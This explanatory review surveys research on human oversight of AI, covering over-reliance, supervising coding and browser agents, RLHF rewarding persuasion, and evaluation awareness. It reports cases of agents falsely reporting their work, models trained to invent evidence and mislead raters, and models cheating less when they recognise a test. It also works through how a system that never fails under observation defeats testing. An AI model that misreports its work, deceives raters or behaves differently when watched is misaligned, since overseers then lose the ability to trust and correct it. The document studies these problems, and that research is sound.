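A method's effect can depend on what people stand to gain or lose. Raees and Papangelis contrast checking an email to one's boss with judging the tone of a tweet. People are less likely to over-rely on AI for the email, because a mistake would have worse consequences for them. An experiment with tweets might therefore overestimate how much help people need to avoid over-relying on AI in important tasks.

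Jain and colleagues offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Among unaided workers, those with the bonus did better than those without it on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%). Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it, even with the bonus. The bonus also reduced the advantage of the evidence display from 6.0 points to 3.5, which was no longer statistically significant. The display may have had less to add because the unaided group was already trying harder.

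Evidence also helps only if people can use it to settle the question. A quotation from a reliable website may be enough to show that a sentence about strawberries is true, but no document can show a loan officer whether an applicant will repay. The applicant's accounts may still show that the model misread a figure.

Even when good evidence exists, people may not look at it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite an earlier study in which people opened at least one of the AI's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own fact-checking experiment, they put the documents one click away in the interface, and 208 online workers named these the most useful source of information in every condition. The workers used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation. All of them saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding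 it would have helped.

The wording of the task mattered too. In a small pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and several read the documents and ignored the AI. For the main experiment, the researchers added a time limit and asked people to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. If they had kept the original question, they might have found that people relied on the same AI much less.

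### Different mistakes, and changes over time

Combining people and AI works best when they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because people and AI made errors that were different enough to cancel out.

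A designer who knows how the AI's mistakes differ from people's might not need to use confidence to decide who answers each question. In FACTS Search, all 12 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one lookup, while the AI did better on questions that required several. Xu and colleagues suggest assigning questions by the number of steps they require. They found this pattern by reading the questions after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new questions.

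Any such pattern may also be temporary. A newer model will make fewer mistakes, and perhaps different ones, so a rule based on the old model could send people the wrong cases. People's skills change too. Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice, but *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which endoscopists became worse at detecting problems without AI after using it routinely. If the bank's officers lost skill in the same way, h would fall on the cases the system sends them. The combined system might still seem to work as before, because the model would handle most applications. The bank would have to keep measuring how well its officers and its current model each do on the doubtful cases to notice the decline.

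## What changes when the AI is an agent that does the whole task?

In most experiments on trust in AI, people judge one answer at a time. An agent gives them more to judge because it carries out a whole task, taking many actions along the way. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with an agent that asks applicants for documents, compares them with the accounts, fills in the file and recommends a decision. The loan officer has to assess a long series of actions, a finished file and the agent's report of what it did. If she no longer reads the accounts herself, she has little knowledge of her own to check the agent's work against.

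### What there is to supervise

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), published by Anthropic, covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. An AI model classified the sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, and some led to more than 100 actions.

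Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right, its mistakes are independent and it never corrects them, it will finish a ten-step task without a mistake 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so they should do better. Still, a supervisor who is right to trust each step may trust the finished work far too much. Many organisations keep runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

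*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, about how they supervise agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

The developers found the code hard to review because they hadn't written it. One developer spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. After each correction, the developers also had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

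To save effort, the developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passed tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the output for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know, where they were least able to catch its mistakes. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when the agents agreed, although both can make the same mistake.

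### Silent defects

The interviews show that experienced developers use these shortcuts, but not how many errors they miss. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured this in an experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me*. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or the AI had done well before. Some did this deliberately, while others realized they were doing it only when something went visibly wrong, such as one who found that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

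In the experiment, 36 people each supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect, which means it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the last two, it failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants could not hand over their work until it passed the checks, so they had to deal with the visible failures. They fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. On the silent-defect tasks, their average confidence that the code met every requirement was 4.13 out of 5. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

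Dissanayake and colleagues don't give separate confidence figures for the other two conditions or say how often people mistakenly repaired correct code. The results therefore show how many defects people missed, but not how well they distinguished correct code from defective code.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check, such as running tests, rereading the requirements or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the defect. On the silent-defect tasks, perceived oversight was high, and people did some checking of their own in 65 of 71 cases (92%), but their oversight was effective in only 39%. The table shows what went wrong in the other cases.

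| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example still gave the right total. To expose the defect, participants had to enter a charge and an equal refund and check whether the total came to zero. Some asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, which helps only if they understand what the tests leave out.

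After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Their confidence hardly changed (4.09, down from 4.17). The feedback may have helped them find defects, but it didn't help them tell when they had missed one. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

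More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The rate also varied by defect, from 8% for one task to 75% for another, so the overall 39% would not apply to other software.

### Making the agent's steps easier to follow

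People might catch more errors if it were easier to see what the agent had done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

The first study used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

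The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake, such as misreading a price.

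In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the detailed record and compared the new display with the old one. Participants judged 77% of the results correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display, so the whole difference came from rejecting two fewer correct results with the new display.

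The new display made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old display. The size of this effect is very uncertain because there were so few cases. The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed, because the researchers based them on the agent's own record. A requirement wrongly recorded as met still got a tick.

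### When the agent's report is wrong

Such a false record appeared in the first of these studies, when a participant asked the agent to order food from a restaurant. The agent's log showed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a similar case from a recorded session with a coding agent. The agent reported that the setup for a package installer was missing, although the source code it had already inspected contained that setup just before the installation command. A supervisor who relied on the report could have spent time adding something that was already there.

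Neither case shows that the agent meant to mislead anyone, and two cases are too few to show how common false reports are. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the agent's explanations were wrong, and said the agent sounded very confident in the wrong ones. A supervisor can catch a false report only by comparing it with something the agent didn't write, such as the cart or the source code. For the loan officer, that means opening some of the applicants' original documents.

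### How approvals become routine

Many agents also ask for permission before they act, which should let the supervisor stop a harmful action. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This alone doesn't show over-trust, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that gives better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the text alone was usually enough to reveal the danger. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. That is close to the 3% of ordinary requests that Claude Code users refuse,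 so by then the testers may barely have been telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random. If it didn't, testers who clicked through quickly could be over-represented among those who had already seen 50 requests. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most of these requests with its automatic check.

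Other research supports the finding that people stop reading such requests. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described clicking through repeated requests without looking closely, and another sometimes turned them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files, and the approval process played a part in 105. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script may give its name but not show its contents.

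As people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users do the former in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Interruptions rise with experience from about 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users may have learned to step in when something looks wrong instead of approving every action. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks, which need more corrections. These rates don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

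### Rare errors

Agents that make fewer mistakes give their supervisors less reason to stay alert. Radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people watching for a rare signal get worse the longer they watch.

Fewer errors can get through even when the officer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10 in 1,000 actions to 1 in 1,000, while the share of errors she catches falls from 50% to 20%. The number that get past her falls from 5 per 1,000 actions to 0.8. But she now stops only one error in every 5,000 actions, where she used to stop 25. If the bank counts on her to prevent a rare but disastrous action, it has much less protection than it would expect from her old record.

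The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues probably understates this problem, because two thirds of the tasks contained a defect. Even so, people seemed to relax quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the real drop may be much smaller.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

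In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor needs skill in the task, attention and an understanding of what the agent is doing. But the agent takes over the work that kept her skilled, and constant requests for approval tire her. So she becomes less able to step in as the agent takes on more. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

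Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval to improve their models. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward agents for producing more of it, and supervisors will then check even less.

The evidence supports some steps of this argument better than others. Skill seems to matter, since the better programmers caught more silent defects. There is also evidence that people can lose skill when they use AI, such as the study in which endoscopists who had used it became worse at detecting problems without it. But Mitchell and colleagues cite such findings from other work and did not measure the skill of people supervising agents over time. In the silent-defect experiment, people who often used agents were no better or worse at catching defects than those who seldom did. With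 36 participants, the experiment can't rule out a loss of skill, but it shows no sign of a large one.

The training loop, in which a model trained on hurried approvals becomes harder to supervise, is still a hypothesis. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found something like its first step when a display that was easier to use made people more confident in their mistakes without reducing how many they made. None of these studies trained a model on hurried approvals to test the effect on supervision.

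Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people only have to evaluate a search result, but have to authorise an agent's actions while it works through a plan. People in the silent-defect experiment improved after feedback, which suggests that some adaptation is possible, but supervisors seldom get such feedback at work. Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that better displays will solve the problem. They reply that displays help but can't cure fatigue or replace missing expertise, and the checklist results support this.

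### Which remedies have support

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and recommend combining them. The studies of agents didn't test the full combination, but several provide evidence about some of the remedies.

Cognitive forcing remedies, such as making the supervisor answer before seeing the AI's answer, had mixed results with single answers. With an agent, working out her own answer could mean doing most of the task. It would be less work to list in advance the cases that could go wrong, such as a charge followed by a refund. That addresses the most common failure in the silent-defect experiment, where people checked only in a general way, but it still needs testing.

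Another group gives the supervisor fewer and more meaningful decisions. The agent acts freely within set limits, then presents a whole unit of work for review. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. People evidently give plans some thought, though they may reject many over taste. Approving a good plan also doesn't protect them if the agent carries it out badly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest supplementing human review with automatic checks, but in the silent-defect experiment some people took a passed check as proof that the code was correct.

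Employers could also monitor how people review, and treat it as a sign of trouble when a supervisor spends less and less time on each task. In the silent-defect experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the difference must be the time the repair took. Comparing times between tasks would also mislead, because people caught the refund error most often (75%) and spent the least time on that task. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better.

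They also recommend planting errors as a test, but seeing an error may not keep people alert for long. In the silent-defect experiment, people caught about the same share of defects before and after a visible failure.

The evidence for breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks is indirect. Anthropic's testers missed more dangerous commands after many requests, which suggests that shorter sessions could help, but the experiment didn't test whether a break would restore their attention. Regular practice without AI might also help, because skilled people catch more problems, but that doesn't show how much practice a supervisor needs to stay skilled.

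Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to choose supervisors who know the task and don't benefit from approving the work. Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that these supervisors don't need to be leading experts. Sessions with apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. However, an AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a session's success doesn't show that the user caught any errors.

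Most of these remedies take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. An employer may be able to get some of that time back by choosing an agent that needs less review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's.

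## Can people judge an AI that knows more than they do, or that may mislead them?

An employer can find out how much review an agent needs only if someone can tell which of its results were right. That becomes harder when AI systems do work that their supervisors couldn't do. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers call methods for supervising such systems scalable oversight, or amplified oversight. These methods try to turn a question that people can't judge into easier ones that they can judge, but the methods still depend on someone knowing when to believe what an AI presents.

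Misplaced trust can do wider harm when people's judgements are used to train a model. A loan officer who accepts a wrong score causes one bad loan, but a mistaken judgement used in training can affect the answers that everyone later gets from the model.

### How approval can reward persuasion

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

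1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts how raters would choose.
3. They train the first model to write answers that get high scores.

Suppose a rater compares a plain, correct answer with a wrong one that quotes an impressive statistic. She can't check the statistic, and she picks the wrong answer. The data include her choice, but not the fact that it was wrong. If other raters do the same, the reward model will give higher scores to answers with impressive statistics. The third step will then train the first model to produce more of these answers, whether or not the statistics are real.

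A slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training makes models more likely to agree with a user's false belief, but much of their mathematics applies to any unwanted trait. In a simplified version with only two kinds of answer, persuasive wrong ones and plain correct ones,

odds after training = odds before × (a/(1 − a))^t.

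The odds are the odds that the model gives a persuasive wrong answer, a is how often raters prefer that answer to a correct one, and t is how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose the model gives the persuasive wrong answer 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer it in 60% of comparisons. Training raises that 20% to 27% at t = 1, 65% at t = 5 and 94% at t = 10. If raters instead preferred the correct answer in 60% of comparisons, training at t = 5 would cut the share of wrong answers to 3%.

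In this version, raters only have to be right more often than not. That may not be enough in practice, because some wrong answers are much more appealing than others. Shapira and colleagues show that when training is strong, a few wrong answers with extremely high scores can dominate, even if correct answers score higher on average. In their experiments, reward models often gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user, and this changed the trained model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

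### What happened in experiments

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and one on chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because their evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

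| | Rise in approval after training | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. The first model invented evidence both before and after training, but people found the later inventions more convincing. The second model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed every test the evaluators thought of.

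The result became well known, but the set-up had serious flaws, which Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe in a post on the ICLR conference's blog, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models never saw the text that the questions were about, so they could not reward answers for being correct. The trained model saw only the beginning of each text, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the model gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows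 how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

The flawed version resembles the situation that oversight researchers fear, in which whoever scores an answer can't check it. The resemblance is loose, because the researchers are worried about models that could find the right answer, and the model here usually couldn't.

A later paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), shows the mechanism more clearly, though with an AI in place of the person. The researchers trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases based on historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The reward depended almost entirely on how much the model raised an AI juror's estimate of the chance of conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims with no basis in it. Against a sceptical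 juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six during training. Logical arguments also persuaded the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from invented claims.

The trained models also became worse at recognising invented claims as false when asked directly, so a supervisor who asked such a model to check its own claims would get less help than before the training. The best remedy combined instructions, examples of honest persuasion and a penalty for misleading tactics. Better detection of invented claims did not reliably help by itself. Wei and colleagues rewarded persuasion directly, which ordinary chatbot training does not do, and used the same AI model as juror and as judge of the tactics. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to people.

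*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the factors that made AI more persuasive in conversations about politics tended to make its claims less accurate. However, training on chosen examples made some models' claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without a significant change in how persuasive the models were.

### What a rater can go by

AISI's agenda starts with the hard case, in which a model knows more than the people whose ratings train it. These raters may be unable to see the real quality of its work, so they have to rely on indirect signs. AISI notes that non-experts can judge human experts partly by their tone, confidence and crispness, and asks whether similar signs exist for AI.

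Like a confidence score, such a sign helps only if it is more common among right answers than wrong ones. If crisp answers are more often correct, raters have good reason to prefer them. But training then rewards crispness in every answer, including the wrong ones, and crispness stops helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Other persuasive features may never have been signs of a correct answer. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing someone's mind.

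When the rater knows something about the subject, her own knowledge is a better sign of whether the advice is good. Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people learned to discount a poor human adviser without ever seeing the right answers, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. This works because frequent disagreement with a competent person is evidence that the adviser is poor. But when the AI knows more than the rater does, most disagreements are due to her own mistakes.

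AISI also asks whether pooling several raters' judgements would help. Pooling removes errors that differ from one rater to the next, but strengthens those that raters share. Suppose a persuasive wrong answer has a 60% chance of convincing each rater, independently of the others. A majority of 11 raters will accept it 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters 98% of the time. Giving more weight to confident raters, another idea in the agenda, helps if they are right more often. It could backfire with answers like those in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where more evaluators were completely certain of wrong answers after the model's training than before.

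A second AI could instead point out flaws in the first one's argument, as in a debate. According to the agenda, dishonest human debaters in early OpenAI experiments could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Researchers then proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity, but more recent experiments with people haven't used it. The agenda calls for experiments with people on a newer kind of debate designed to cope with hidden flaws.

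### Do raters ignore AI help or follow it slavishly?

Raters may have weaker AI systems to help them. One question in the agenda is whether raters tend to rely on this help too little or too much, given how accurate it is. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. It covers judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Rishub Jain led both this study and the earlier fact-checking study.

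Both forms of help were versions of ones Xu and colleagues had tried. Anthropic's Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, and Google's Gemini broke questions into parts, many with suggested answers. The table shows how often the most common answer among three raters was right.

| Help given to raters | All items | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (items split by whether Sonnet was right) | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
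| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| None (items split by whether Gemini was right) | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Question in parts, from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

(The "AI right" column is a calculation from other figures in the paper.)

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters with help caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes. This looks more like relying on the AI too much than too little. When the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of items and 16% on another. That is worse than picking at random, even though the display did not show which answer the AI ranked highest. Perhaps raters tended to make the same mistakes as the AI.

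The effect also appeared in safety judgements. Raters correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two forms of help. With help, they did better on safe plans, so it may have made them more lenient without making them better at telling safe plans from unsafe ones. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect.

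### What a clean record is worth

Someone who can't judge a system's answers may still trust it because it has never failed a test. How much the record is worth depends on what a bad system would have done in the same tests. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% chance that a system is bad, meaning that it would cause serious harm in real use, and that a good system passes every test. If a bad one would fail 1% of tests, independently of each other, it would pass 500 in a row with a probability of 0.99^500, or about 0.66%. After 500 clean tests, the chance that the system is bad is

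(0.1 × 0.0066)/(0.1 × 0.0066 + 0.9) ≈ 0.07%.

Now suppose a bad system never fails while anyone is watching. It is certain to pass all 500 tests, as a good one is, so the chance remains 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. The table also shows a case between these two.

| If the system is bad, it would | Chance it is bad after 500 clean tests | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail 1% of tests | 0.07% | Practically zero |
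| Recognise nine tests in ten and fail 1% of the rest | 6.3% | 0.07% |
| Never fail a test | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, more testing still works but takes ten times as long. The developer may also be unsure which row applies. If she thinks that one in five bad systems would never fail a test and the rest would fail 1% of tests, 500 clean tests lower the chance that the system is bad to about 2.2%, and more tests would barely lower it further. A supervisor who then trusted the system completely would be relying on a test record that some bad systems would also have.

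### Do AI systems behave differently in tests?

Current models sometimes recognise tests, and in some cases this seems to improve their behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). peralice calls the post's results very tentative, and this one concerns a single task.

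*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, found a similar pattern without changing the instructions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. But the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence of mentioning a test on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the correct behaviour in a test might be to refuse, then carried out the dangerous instruction.

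An AI that recognises a test can also behave worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may act badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Its results improved substantially when it was told what the test measured, and got substantially worse when it was told the wrong purpose. The tests may therefore have exaggerated the danger from these agents.

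A developer needs to know how often a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested, and also the direction and size of the change. Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to trust the system more or less than its test results suggest.

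More realistic tests may help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of test awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In simulations of real use, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This makes the first row of the table more plausible, but a model might recognise a test without showing signs researchers can detect.

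### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that overseers be aware of automation bias, does not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

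Critics argue that required oversight can create trust that a system doesn't deserve. There is strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but limited evidence that the human reduces its risks. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines a hospital where doctors review treatment plans written by an AI. Patients, who can't check the plans themselves, may trust them more because a doctor approved them, or expect her to explain and change them, even if she can't do either.

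In the article's example, DocBot is right 90% of the time and doctors working alone are right 80% of the time. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 of DocBot's plans, each of which has only one alternative, and changes 5% of the correct ones. That spoils 45 plans, so the review improves accuracy only if she corrects more than 45 of the 100 wrong ones. If she corrects only 30, accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%, though patients may feel safer.

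The article calls the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve" but does not conclude that hospitals should remove the doctor. It argues that oversight can also give patients someone to question and a way to contest decisions, and that the law should specify which of these purposes oversight is meant to serve. A doctor who can't improve DocBot's accuracy might still be worth having for these purposes if she has the authority and knowledge to fulfill them.

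In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to agents, which companies design to work largely without people. Many agents may also fall outside Article 14, because the Act does not automatically class an agent as high-risk.

### The case for better AI raters and better routing

If people are such unreliable judges, improving their trust may be the wrong priority. Xu and colleagues note that simple human oversight is hard to scale and that AI often does better. On this view, researchers would gain more by building better AI raters or improving routing. Jain and colleagues had some success with routing in fact-checking.

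In Shi and colleagues' results, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and unaided raters on 62.5%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%, while giving raters help improved their accuracy by at most 2 points. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and forms of help, even the available rule that turned out best in each case was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the person and the AI.

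The same data are evidence against replacing people with a second AI. Sonnet and Gemini tended to make the same mistakes, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached only 74.9% on the test items, compared with 78% to 79% for either model paired with people. A new model with different weaknesses could change this.

Even with better AI raters, someone still has to decide how far to trust them. Shi and colleagues could fit their rules and measure their accuracy because they chose tasks with reliable answers. A developer has no such answers to compare an AI rater's verdicts with when nobody can check the work. She could test the rater on easier work and assume it does as well on harder work, but a rater that prefers persuasive answers might pass that test because the persuasive answer to an easier task is usually also correct.

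## Can oversight work without calibrated trust?

Most methods of calibrating people's trust have had small or unreliable effects, and even routing cases by the AI's confidence requires someone to check whether that confidence matches its accuracy. Some researchers therefore want a goal other than calibrated trust, while others want to arrange the work so that people's trust in the AI matters less.

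### Decisions with no right answer to compare

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol argue against making appropriate trust the goal. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is right about the distance and the hiker takes its advice, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. By the usual definition this is appropriate reliance, because the hiker accepted correct advice, but we learn little from that about whether the hiker decided well. Waiting for the fog to clear or turning back might have been better.

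Benk and Sokol distinguish between small and large worlds to explain the problem. In a small-world problem, people know what could happen and what would follow from each choice. They also know the probabilities, or could find them out. In a large-world problem, nobody can list all the possibilities or obtain the missing facts. Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie the theory of expected utility, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large-world problems.

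Calibrated trust takes a small world for granted. Someone must be able to say which outputs are correct. The standard of correctness also has to stay the same, which it may not do if the AI changes what the user wants, as when a student asks for help with a career plan and comes away with a new ambition. And someone must have settled the question before the AI answers it. Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels of decision, which in the bank would be:

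- **Choice:** whether to lend to this applicant.
- **Strategy:** whether to follow the score, check the accounts or ask a colleague.
- **Structure:** what the bank wants from its lending, and what else it could offer, such as a smaller loan.

Calibrated trust helps the loan officer decide whether to delegate the choice to the model, but delegation is only one possible strategy. Even with perfectly calibrated trust in the score, she could still turn away someone who would have been a good customer for a smaller loan.

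The older theory covers part of the hiker's problem. Lee and See's idea of functional specificity implies that the hiker should trust the tool about distances but not about safety. But the idea doesn't help the hiker decide whether to keep walking.

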